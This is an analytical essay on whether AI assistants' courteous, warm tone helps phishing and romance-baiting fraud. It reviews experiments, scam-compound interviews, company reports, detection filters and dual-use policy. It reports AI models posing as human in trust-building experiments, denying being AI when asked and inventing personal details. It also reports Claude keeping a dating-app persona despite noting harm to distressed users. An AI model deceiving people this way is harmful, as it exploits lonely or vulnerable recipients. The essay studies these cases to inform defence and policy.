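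The participants' explanations are the most direct evidence on tone, because the researchers left the tone largely to the model, apart from asking for a more casual one in unofficial messages. Participants explained what did and didn't convince them about the emails they had ranked highest and lowest. They mentioned style as often as personalisation, but their opinions about it were much more divided:

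| What participants commented on | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits, favours and rewards | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Personal relevance | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| Urgency and pressure | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Style, including tone and clarity | 46.6% | 53.4% |
| The requested action | 23.6% | 76.4% |

Some participants trusted an email because it was friendly or casual in the way their colleagues were. Others found the emails "overly flattering" or "a bit too friendly", and stock pleasantries also aroused suspicion. Francia and colleagues conclude that style helps when it matches workplace norms, as politeness theory predicts.

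Participants were almost evenly split on whether pressure made an email more believable. Their views therefore don't clearly support the suggestion in *PEEK* that a calmer tone might make phishing more persuasive.

### How much of the advantage comes from tone?

Personalisation seems the most likely to affect clicks directly, but it overlaps with warmth. Mentioning somebody's research or current project shows interest in them, which is a form of positive politeness. Some of what these experiments count as personalisation may therefore work because the recipient feels noticed. But a model with a brisk, neutral persona could mention the same project, and the request would still be relevant.

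Low cost may matter even more to a fraudster than how convincing each email is. Czybik and colleagues estimate that each personalised AI email cost about three cents, or about 30 cents per click at a click rate of 10%. Their human expert took 11 hours and 40 minutes to produce 100 emails that got 24 clicks, which is about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. The AI emails were less than half as effective, but a fraudster could afford to send them to everyone. In the 2024 experiment, Heiding and colleagues estimated that an AI email cost about four cents and replaced 34 minutes of manual work, and that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large. Making the model less warm would not reduce these savings.

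The effect of fluency is harder to judge, because competent writers wrote the human emails in the German experiment. GPT-4o's generic email did no better than a correct one written by a person. But many fraudsters write poorly in their victims' language, so an AI model could improve their emails far more than these results suggest. A proper test would compare a fraudster's own clumsy draft with a corrected version in the same tone, and none of these experiments did that.

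The evidence suggests that tone has a small effect on average, perhaps because what pleases one recipient puts off another. The best comparison found no advantage for the courteous email, and complaints about style slightly outnumbered praise in the survey. But a small effect could still do harm. The upper end of the plausible range in the German experiment is 0.9 percentage points, or about a fifth more clicks than the blunt email received. At that rate, a fraudster who sent a million emails would get 9,000 extra clicks.

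## What happens when the fraud depends on a friendship or romance?

In romance-baiting, the fraudster and the victim may write to each other every day for months before either mentions money. If a warm manner helps with any kind of fraud, it should help with this one.

Gilad Gressel and his colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 were more senior people such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers divide the fraud into three stages:

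1. In the "Hook" stage, workers contact large numbers of strangers, often by pretending to have texted a wrong number. They drop people who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply.
2. In the "Line" stage, they build up trust over weeks or months through daily conversation and emotional support, usually while posing as somebody attractive and successful.
3. In the "Sinker" stage, senior staff take over. They introduce the victim to a fake investment platform, let the victim make small profits, and then press for larger sums.

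In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. The other 13% handled the Sinker stage, management, money laundering and technical work. The researchers don't give a separate figure for the Line stage. Most of the labour in this division went into conversation, though other compounds may be organised differently.

Warmth could be most useful in the Line stage, and scam companies were teaching it long before their workers had ChatGPT. A Malaysian trafficking victim described receiving scripts to copy and paste and training in how to provide "emotional value" to the target. The playbook the researchers examined relies on flattery, caring messages that also give instructions, an invented tragic past, and displays of wealth and expertise. To estimate how much a model's manner adds, we should therefore compare the model with a worker using a script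 designed to be warm.

A scammer's manner can matter in the Sinker stage too. One victim, who had refused to invest because it seemed risky, recalled that "he kept reassuring me, saying that my caution was a good thing". The scammer also apologised for any discomfort. But he changed the request too, suggesting that the victim start by helping to manage his account, so we can't tell how much the reassurance and deference contributed. A person probably wrote those messages, since insiders said their companies trusted only skilled staff with this stage.

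### What scam workers use AI for

From late 2024 the researchers asked insiders more about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period reported using ChatGPT daily. At least three quarters described using AI language tools for tasks such as polishing a draft's tone, translating, and drafting replies from the chat history. Fewer described trials of more automation, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a model running the whole Line stage. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and other contacts, so these results don't show that every scam worker uses ChatGPT.

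Many of these workers can choose the tone. One, who spoke no English, preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because "you can ask it to use different emotional tones". Some managers also shared saved prompts that had worked well, including some for a warm, affectionate tone. A worker who asks for warmth would probably get it even from a model that is brisk by default. The default manner may matter more when a worker pastes in a conversation and only asks for a reply, but the interviews don't show how often that happens.

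Scam workers need languages and expertise as well as charm. Di Girolamo examined a translation program that covers over 100 languages and includes a role-play chatbot built on GPT-4. The chatbot stores what a worker enters about a profession and suggests replies, which could help someone with little education pose as a specialist. Another program tracks emotional shifts in targets' replies, probably so that managers can judge how well workers are doing.

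Speed may matter even more to these scammers. DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026), a republished Associated Press investigation, describes a man trafficked from India who had four days to make each victim fall in love. He chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift, using software built on American AI models, while supervisors patrolled with electric batons. His records show about 50,000 targets in a month, so most conversations can't have gone far beyond the opening messages.

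A model can answer 100 people promptly and refer to what each of them said before, which is closer attention than any person could give so many at once. They may take this attention for affection even if the model's wording is fairly neutral.

### A week of texting

Gressel's team then tested whether a model could build trust without a human scammer. Of the 32 people who enrolled in the main experiment, 22 finished. Participants believed they were chatting with two people for a study of how relationships form online. One was a university staff member with six hours of training. The other was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o handling summaries and other background tasks.

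Participants texted each partner for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. The conversations were platonic, and both partners followed agendas based on scam playbooks. The model's agenda moved from small talk to more personal subjects and included a day of pretending to be ill. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

Participants then rated how much they trusted each partner:

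| Scale | What it covers | Gap in the model's favour | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Being able to confide in the partner | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Connection | Feeling close to the partner and less lonely | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliability | Expecting the partner to keep promises | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Online trust | Feeling able to trust the partner in chat | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| Overall | The scales combined | 0.64 | 0.007 |

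The paper labels the gaps *r*, which usually means a correlation. But the gaps match the p-values only if each is the average difference between the two partners' ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a gap of 0.70 would mean that roughly three in four participants trusted the model more.

Two of the three statements on the emotional trust scale are about whether the partner would want to listen, so the scale favours an attentive partner. Reliability seems closer to what a victim has to believe before handing over money, and the gap on that scale was smaller and could be due to chance. But with only 22 people, the true gaps on the two scales could easily be the same size.

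The model also got more people to install its app, about 10 (46%) compared with about 4 (18%) for the human partners. The paper calls the difference significant but reports no test of it. The 95% confidence intervals are about 24% to 68% for the model and 5% to 40% for the humans.

Since every participant received both requests, the strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed both apps, which the paper doesn't report. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's, then six people installed only the model's app and nobody installed only the human's. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, the split is ten to four, and the probability rises to 18%. The model was probably better at getting people to comply, but its true advantage could be negligible or as large as 50 percentage points.

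### Was friendliness the reason?

The researchers think the model probably succeeded partly because it came across as caring and a good listener, and they point out that AI assistants are known for being friendly and upbeat. Some participants' remarks support this explanation. One called the model "a very good listener" and said it "made me feel heard and understood". Another described it as "nice and pleasant company" and "almost addictive". But the researchers don't report how many participants made such remarks, or what they liked about the human partners.

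Another participant enjoyed the conversations but suspected an AI "because of how nice and caring his answers are". The model denied it and won the participant over with invented details of an ordinary life, such as working from home and missing his parents.

After learning that one of their two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight. Hindsight may explain why people didn't act on their doubts earlier, but random guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so something about the model's messages must have been distinctive. This may have included its manner and its unusually broad knowledge, which had made some participants suspicious during the week.

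The amount of contact could also explain the extra trust. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model. The paper describes this as nearly twice as many as they sent to the human, but even 70% is 2.3 times as many. The model was also set up to restart a conversation after a long silence if the participant seemed open to it. Frequent contact may have built trust whatever the tone, and a brisk model could send just as many messages. Or a pleasant tone may have made people want more contact, which would fit the suggestion from the petition experiments that the main obstacle to persuasion may be getting people to engage at all.

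The model's instructions also told it to be emotionally attentive and deeply interested in the participant's life. The human partners received the same instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain why the model did better. Perhaps it followed them more consistently. Assistant training may well have helped, since it teaches models to follow instructions and respond kindly. But if so, the advantage came from the model's skill at showing warmth when instructed, rather than from warmth it showed without being asked. A developer could make an assistant brisk by default without removing that skill.

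The researchers also added software that made the model text more like a person, for example by delaying its replies and adding small typing mistakes. This mattered because it helped the model pass as human, and participants might have responded very differently to the same kindness if they had known it came from a machine. The software probably didn't make participants prefer the model to a real person, who already types like one.

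The two partners also recommended different apps, which may explain some of the difference in compliance. The humans suggested a puzzle game. The model suggested a productivity app that, two days earlier, it had mentioned helping a friend improve. Trying that app may have felt like doing someone a small favour, which would have given participants more reason to agree even if they had liked both partners equally.

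Finally, the human partners were university staff who took part as one of their regular duties, not scammers. The headline of Greenberg's (2026) *Wired* article on the experiment, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, therefore goes further than the evidence. The researchers think real scammers would do better than the staff did because they have months of practice and a desperate need to succeed. That is possible, but a scammer who is an exhausted captive with 100 conversations open might be less attentive than a university employee.

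Friendliness probably contributed to the model's success. Participants mentioned it, and the biggest gap was on the scale about being listened to. But no participant talked to a model with a neutral manner, so we can't tell from the experiment how much friendliness contributed.

### Reports from companies and police

The dating-app studio's Claude personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks that Anthropic examined, or at most about 94 per user on average. Users had a quota of messages and matches and paid for more. The studio therefore earned money from the conversations and didn't need to steer anybody towards an investment. In this kind of business, a manner that keeps people talking is directly profitable.

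However, Anthropic says little about the personas' tone and gives no figures for users' losses. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to chat, make video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps seemed genuine. These workers chose from replies suggested by another company's model. The studio may have known whether users spent more on Claude's personas or on the workers, but Anthropic published no comparison.

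In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in persona in its reply. Some of these exchanges involved users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Kind replies might comfort a lonely or ill person but also give them more reason to keep paying.

OpenAI's reports suggest that fraudsters' use of AI has become more automated. *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate and write short comments. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators used ChatGPT themselves alongside an automated chatbot.

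*OpenAI shares details from thwarted romance scams, fake law firms* quotes a passage saying that this dating agency's messages used "romantic and sexually-explicit language". The messages directed men to fake dating services, which then asked for increasingly large payments to complete "tasks". This is one of the few specific descriptions of tone in the company reports. The tone doesn't resemble an assistant's courteous manner, and the operators probably requested it.

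OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers another group in Cambodia, which used ChatGPT for romance and investment scams, gambling schemes and impersonating the police. The group drafted romantic messages with ChatGPT, and according to Bitdefender's *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks*, also used it for advertisements, translation and internal paperwork. A tender manner might help the romance scams, while someone posing as a police officer may need to frighten people. *The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era*, by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, similarly describes messaging scams as building either trust or fear.

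KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, a local news story from September 2026 that draws on an FBI interview, reports that losses to romance scams rose 38% in the previous year. Older Americans lost over $500 million. These police figures don't show why losses rose, and they don't distinguish AI-written messages from others, let alone warm messages from neutral ones.

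### Cheaper conversations

The insiders told Gressel's team that the main barrier to full automation was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than running a model. That may no longer be true. Francis, Bright and Gallacher simulated romance scams in *Cheap Date?* (2026) and found that medium-sized open models, which anyone can download and run, could do the work for less than a tenth of the cost of human labour. Very small models couldn't run the scams by themselves.

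Lower costs could lead to new victims even if the messages became no more persuasive. Scam workers currently drop people with little money because weeks of conversation with them wouldn't be profitable. If each conversation cost a tenth as much, deceiving people with far smaller savings would become worthwhile.

Francis and colleagues also found that the most advanced models' safety features held up against their simulated scams. Claude's behaviour on the dating apps shows that such protection can fail. But if the leading models usually refuse, fraudsters who want to automate have a good reason to use open models instead. They can also retrain an open model to write in any tone, and making Claude or ChatGPT less warm would not prevent that.

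## Can recipients or filters treat a courteous manner as a warning sign?

A considerate letter used to take time and skill to write, so readers could reasonably treat it as some evidence that the writer was competent and cared about them. Fraudsters increasingly use AI models, which tend to write polished, civil messages, so it might seem sensible to distrust polish and civility, though doing so would reverse that old habit.

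### What courtesy used to cost

A thoughtful letter fits economists' idea of a costly signal fairly well. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, such a signal is informative when it is easier to send for people who have a desirable quality than for people who lack it, because then mostly the former will bother. Someone who knows and likes the recipient can easily think of something kind to say, whereas a fraudster with a thousand targets would have to research each of them. If an AI model can write the letter in seconds for either sender, readers should learn much less from it.

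The best evidence that this happens comes from job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and a price. Before AI writing tools spread, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, on bids of $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After the tools spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted completion. In a simulated market without written signals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

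Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform before and after it introduced a one-click tool for writing proposals in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring a proposal and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for proposals written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which were which, so workers' honest effort became less valuable too. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake.

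Recipients of letters could adapt in the same way, by giving less weight to how a message sounds and more to whether they know the sender. But employers on this platform get far more practice at judging proposals than most people get at spotting fraud. They see about 50 proposals per job and find out how their choices turn out, and those with recent hiring experience adjusted the most.

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested courtesy more directly in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. They had 119 people read a message from a fictional friend, John, who either apologised or blamed the reader for a failed event. Some messages carried a label saying AI had helped write them. Participants rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write that way. The researchers then divided the warm-person rating by the sum of the two.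 A result of 0.5 means the message is not evidence that the sender is warm or cold.

| Message | No label | "Written with the help of AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.50 |

With the label, the apology no longer counted as evidence of warmth. The change for blame could be due to chance, but a second experiment with 280 people supported the same interpretation. In that experiment, the label made John seem less warm when he thanked or apologised, but not when he bragged or blamed. So readers seem to think AI help weakens the evidence in a message, rather than that it shows bad character.

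ChatGPT had written all of these messages, including the unlabelled ones. Readers therefore accepted an AI-written apology as good evidence of warmth when they weren't told that AI wrote it, and a fraudster won't tell them.

Suspicion that a text involves AI might lower trust even without a label. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a "Replicant Effect", in which readers trust AI-written text less when they believe they are seeing a mix of AI and human writing. Yet readers don't seem to become suspicious readily. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026), 214 people saw unlabelled posts, and AI rewriting had no detectable effect on their trust. Posts from the most detailed prompt were easier to recognise as AI-altered, but readers trusted them *more*, even though that prompt had told the model to add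 an idea that wasn't in the original.

### Why a fraudster might prefer a crude message

The absurdity of many scam messages has long given recipients a different warning sign. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) argued that this absurdity can be profitable. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised money, although the country was already widely associated with this fraud. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but the scammer has to spend time on a long conversation with each person who replies. An outlandish story puts off sceptics, who would probably have backed out before paying, and leaves the people most likely to pay.

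Herley writes the scammer's expected return as

$$R = (d \cdot t \cdot G - (1-d) \cdot f \cdot C) \cdot N$$

Here *N* is the number of people and *d* is the share of them who would eventually pay. The scammer pursues a fraction *t* of those who would pay, gaining *G* from each after costs, and a fraction *f* of those who wouldn't, losing *C* on each. A scammer who pursues everyone makes a profit only if

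$$d > \frac{C}{G+C}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each victim pays $2,000 and that the scammer talks to everyone who replies. A crude email draws 100 replies and a polished one 5,000, but only 10 and 30 of these people, respectively, would ever pay. The scammer's profit then depends on the cost of a conversation:

| Email | Replies | Victims | Profit at $20 per conversation | Profit at $0.20 per conversation |
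|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 100 | 10 | $18,000 | $19,980 |
| Polished | 5,000 | 30 | −$40,000 | $59,000 |

If each conversation costs a scammer $20, the scammer breaks even only if at least 1% of the people who reply send money, and only 0.6% of those who answer the polished email do. At 20 cents per conversation, the threshold falls to 0.01%, so the polished email becomes the better choice and the number of victims triples.

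In *LLMs and Phishing*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan expected AI to matter less for the opening email than for the work of persuading people afterwards. They thought sceptical people had been safe partly because scammers didn't want to talk to them, and that this protection disappears when AI can carry on the conversation with little human effort.

Cheaper conversations also weaken a defence that Herley proposed. Volunteers known as scam-baiters pose as promising victims to waste scammers' time, and Herley calculated that adding enough decoys could make some frauds unprofitable. If a conversation costs a hundredth as much, it takes a hundred times as many decoys to cause scammers the same loss.

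Herley inferred his account from a mathematical model, since he had no records of scammers' profits or reasons. It also concerns implausible stories more than manner. A courteous assistant could write a very gracious letter from a fictitious prince, and it would still put off sceptics. An assistant gives fraudsters a reason to abandon such stories by reducing the work of corresponding with targets, not by being courteous.

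### Recognising AI is different from recognising fraud

People are poor at telling whether AI wrote a short text. Participants in the experiment by Joos and colleagues were right 49% of the time and tended to assume a human author when unsure. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), 25 people judged test messages aimed at them personally. They knew GPT-4 had written some of the messages, but identified the author correctly in 156 of 300 cases, or 52%.

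Asking the sender whether it is an AI doesn't help much either. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that had been instructed to pose as human. Asked questions such as "Are you a bot?" a total of 300 times, none of them admitted to being an AI.

Better recognition would be of limited use anyway, because honest people send AI-written text too. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot available. Most pasted its text almost word for word, including those warned that an AI detector would scan their work. Other people then compared pairs of these pieces and chose the one "written by a human", although both writers had used the chatbot. They picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because the roughly 2,000 comparisons involved only 41 documents,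 and a few unusual ones could have produced the result.

AI authorship is weaker evidence of fraud when more honest senders use AI. Suppose an inbox holds 1,000 honest messages and 10 fraudulent ones, and AI wrote all 10 frauds. If AI also wrote 5% of the honest messages, a perfect AI detector would flag 60 messages, and one in six would be a fraud. If AI wrote half of the honest messages, the detector would flag 510, and only 2% would be frauds, compared with 1% of the whole inbox. The flag would then be almost useless.

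People do better when they judge a text's content than when they judge who wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of disinformation, participants correctly judged the truth of 65.8% of true AI-written texts and 75.1% of false ones. They were right about who wrote only 44.6% of the true texts and 58.6% of the false ones. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), people sorted invented workplace emails into phishing and legitimate ones with 82.1% accuracy, but accepted about a quarter of the phishing emails as genuine. People would probably miss more in their ordinary mail, where they have no reason to expect a test.

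### Detectors that analyse style

Software can pick up patterns in style that people overlook. Eze and Shamir (2024), in *Analysis and prevention of AI-based phishing email attacks*, had an AI service write 865 phishing emails and trained several programs to tell them apart from other mail. One program that analysed word use was 99.3% accurate. Another, which analysed style, was 98% accurate and caught every AI-written email in the test. The AI-written emails had shorter sentences, longer words and a more positive tone.

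But people had written all the other mail, much of it many years earlier. It came from an older spam collection, Nigerian scams, and the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. The programs may therefore have learned to distinguish AI from human writing, or recent mail from old, rather than fraud from honest mail. Subject matter would also have helped them. In a sample of 100 AI-written emails, 84 asked the reader to verify or update an account or reported suspicious activity in one, which few Enron employees had reason to write about.

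The test included no legitimate AI-written mail, so it doesn't measure how often the detectors would flag a courteous note that an honest person had drafted with ChatGPT. Eze and Shamir recommend using such tools to warn people rather than to delete mail automatically. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025) reports 96% accuracy using 60 stylistic features, but it covered only 63 phishing emails. Its most useful features included the number of commands, which reflects pressure more than courtesy.

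Style may not distinguish honest from dishonest uses of AI. People's writing often changes in small ways when they lie, but according to *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019), language models write in much the same style whether the content is true or false.

A fairer test also needs honest AI-written mail. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) had a model rewrite each of 3,300 real phishing, spam and legitimate emails six times. AI had therefore written six-sevenths of every category, so AI authorship was no clue to fraud. Two language models then classified all 23,100 emails, first from the subject and text alone and then with the sender, links and attachments included.

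| Model | Information | Legitimate mail called phishing | Phishing called legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text only | 398 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text, sender, links, attachments | 215 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Text only | 29 | 1,190 |

Gemini missed very little phishing but raised many false alarms, while Qwen did the reverse. If about a third of the emails were legitimate, Gemini wrongly flagged roughly 5% of those when it had only the text, which is too many for a filter that blocks mail.

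Details such as the sender's address nearly halved these false alarms, which suggests they are better evidence than the wording. However, part of the improvement came from the test's design. A model had invented many of the addresses and links, and its instructions required deceptive or invented domains for phishing but allowed real ones for legitimate mail.

A message's manner can also be evidence of deception when it doesn't match the supposed sender's usual style. *Phishing Mitigation Techniques* (2021) describes filters that build a profile of how each sender usually writes and flag messages that don't fit. A filter of this kind could catch an oddly gracious email from a blunt manager. It would also flag the manager's own email when he first used an AI assistant, because AI editing moves people's writing away from their usual style. It can't help with a stranger on a dating app, because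 there are no earlier messages to compare.

### Filters that react to harmful content

Gressel's team tested three filters that developers can use to check a chatbot's messages: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They used GPT-4.1 to create 250 romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days of friendly contact before any demand for money. Experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the conversations for realism. The team also created 250 conversations each for tax scams, online-shopping scams and ordinary chats. They counted a conversation as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

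| Conversations | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Every flag on a romance-baiting conversation was a mistake. OpenAI's filter, for instance, classified a message about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. The filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations, but this is not evidence of partial success. Each conversation had 210 to 350 messages, so wrongly flagging about one message in 1,300 would be enough to produce that rate.

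The filters failed because friendly conversation lacks the features they respond to. OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly detect hostile or otherwise harmful language, so they also missed the tax scams. Llama Guard also covers crimes such as fraud, and the tax scams had clearer signs of it because they were short, urgent and threatening. Real tax scams may be less obvious, since GPT-4.1 had instructions to include the typical signs in these.

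Each message in this part of the scam is harmless on its own, so it would be a little unfair to call the romance-baiting result a malfunction. A filter strict enough to flag the messages' warmth would also flag messages between friends. Making an assistant less warm wouldn't solve this either, because neutral small talk contains no more evidence of a crime than affectionate small talk.

### Judging the whole conversation

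Gressel's team therefore propose examining how a conversation develops over time. Unusually fast intimacy and talk of investments are each common, but the first followed by the second is a recognisable pattern. This seems more promising than judging tone, because a fraudster can change a message's tone with one instruction but must eventually steer the victim towards a payment.

Few companies can see the whole pattern of a romance scam. Scammers encourage their targets to move from dating sites to encrypted messaging apps, so the dating site can see only the beginning. The developer of an AI model may see the friendly replies that scam workers draft with it, but skilled staff usually take over when money comes up. A bank can see the payment but not the messages that led to it. Anyone trying to combine this information would have to collect months of intimate messages, nearly all from people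 who have done nothing wrong.

The researchers faced a small version of this problem. Their ethical rules didn't allow them to send real conversations to the companies that run the filters, so they had to use invented ones. Software on the recipient's phone could reduce the loss of privacy by analysing messages without sending them anywhere. But the recipient would have to switch it on and believe its warnings, and someone who already trusts a new partner has little reason to do either.

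Any such detector would also need realistic conversations to learn from. SC Media describes research by a co-founder of BeeSafe AI, who uses AI to keep up long exchanges with romance-baiting scammers. These exchanges could supply complete examples of the fraud without exposing a victim's messages. Measuring false alarms would still require examples of honest courtship, including couples who discuss money early on, and those conversations are private.

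## Should the choice of a model's personality count as a dual-use decision?

If neither recipients nor filters can make much use of a message's manner, that leaves the developers, who choose their models' personas and know that some users are fraudsters. Their position resembles that of a biologist whose work on a virus could lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Regulators call such work "dual use", but the term has a weak sense and a strong one, and a persona fits the weak sense much more easily.

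### Weapons parts and viruses

In export control, a dual-use item is a civilian product that also has military uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, publishes criteria for choosing which items to control. An item should be a major or key element in developing, producing or improving military capabilities. The countries also consider whether they can specify the item clearly and objectively and control its export effectively, and whether buyers can get it elsewhere. Their shorter list of more sensitive items leaves out general commercial materials.

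In biology, dual-use concerns are mostly about knowledge. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, quote the most widely accepted definition, from the Fink Report, a 2004 American study. It covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies that threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Much ordinary biology could meet that description. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a federal advisory board narrowed the idea in 2007 because it thought only a small set of experiments should raise significant issues. The board called these "dual use research of concern".

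This category became part of US policy after a dispute about bird flu research. Researchers had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air among mammals. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended against publishing their full methods, but three months later it voted for publication of revised papers. The US government then introduced a policy for projects that involved at least one of 15 named agents and toxins and at least one of seven types of experiment, such as those that make a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Researchers on these projects had to assess the risks and, if necessary, agree on a plan to reduce them. According to the National Academies, the aim was to oversee such research rather than to prohibit it.

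American policy has since become stricter. In July 2026, a new policy replaced the previous oversight rules, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The new policy bans federal funding for research that poses the highest risks to society without commensurate benefits. The United States Government (2026) states in the policy that some research should not go ahead anywhere "in any circumstance".

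Something is dual-use in the weak sense if somebody could misuse it, and in the strong sense if that misuse is serious and foreseeable enough to call for review before release. Grinbaum and Adomaitis illustrate the problem with the weak sense using kitchen knives, which account for at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. They suggest requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, through malicious or negligent use, for something to count as dual-use.

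A warm persona is clearly dual-use in the weak sense, since the operators of the Telegram bot sold access to one for romance scams. Telephones and courses in business correspondence are also dual-use in this sense, so the label has practical consequences only if a persona is dual-use in the strong sense.

### From viruses to language models

Researchers have applied the concept of dual use to language models in general, but not to their personalities. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who work on language technology and proposed a checklist for spotting dual-use problems. They describe dual use as "the intentional, harmful reuse of technology and scientific artefacts". That definition covers fraudsters' use of an assistant, but a developer can't use it to identify which features of the assistant deserve attention.

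Grinbaum and Adomaitis go further and argue that research on powerful language models should count as dual use research of concern. They look for a digital equivalent of each of the seven types of experiment from biology. Their equivalent of experiments that let a pathogen infect new hosts is the low cost of language models, which lets more people misuse them, for instance for spear phishing. Their equivalent of experiments that make a population more susceptible is society's growing dependence on AI-generated content.

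These analogies are rather loose. Each biological category describes a specific change that makes a pathogen more dangerous, so a reviewer can check whether a proposed experiment would cause it. The digital versions mostly describe general traits of language models, so nearly any capable model would qualify. Comparing a warm model with the same model without the warmth is a more useful way to assess a persona. If the warm model is no more dangerous to recipients, the persona isn't what makes it dual-use.

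Warmth would also fit the export-control criteria poorly, even if we ignored their military purpose, because anyone can get it elsewhere and it is hard to specify objectively. Researchers can score a text's warmth, but no single score would be suspicious, since a letter of condolence should be much warmer than a parking notice.

### The case for the label

Developers can foresee that people will use AI assistants for fraud, because they publish reports about it themselves. They can also see that at least one seller has advertised "high EQ" to scammers. A developer who makes a model warmer therefore can't claim not to know that scammers might want that warmth too. Good intentions don't settle the matter either. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026), a post on a bioethics blog, argues that discussions of dual use should not focus narrowly on intent, because responsibility for the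 risks is shared.

Opponents can reply that developers foresee fraud, but not *additional* fraud caused by courtesy. This distinction is fair, but developers are well placed to measure whether courtesy adds any, and a company that chooses not to has a weaker excuse than one that can't.

Supporters of the label have a better argument, based on consent. A user who finds an assistant too gushing can ask it to stop or use another one, but the recipient of a ghostwritten message has no such choice. Market pressure might eventually correct a persona that misleads users, because users can complain or leave, while recipients have no comparable way to influence the developer.

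Nobody consents to the tone of a human fraudster's letter either, and we would normally blame the fraudster rather than whoever taught him to write. Grinbaum and Adomaitis would divide responsibility more widely, among everyone involved, including those who select the training data, the company that makes the system, any intermediary and the final user. They think a developer's share should be limited, like parents' responsibility for their children. On this view a developer owes recipients some care but isn't liable for everything a user does.

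Finally, a model's default personality can affect an enormous number of messages, whereas a teacher of letter-writing influences a few hundred pupils. At that scale, an effect too small for any recipient to notice could still produce many victims. But the same default reaches far more honest messages than fraudulent ones, so scale increases the benefits of courtesy as well as the harm.

### The case against

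Any user can ask for a warm tone, and serious fraudsters often specify much more. According to Anthropic, the dating-app studio instructed its personas never to disclose that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Because the instructions were so detailed, the model's default manner probably made little difference.

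Fraudsters can also use another model. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, partly because it feared misuse, but two master's students reproduced the model and put it online before OpenAI released its own. A warm style is far easier to reproduce than a whole model.

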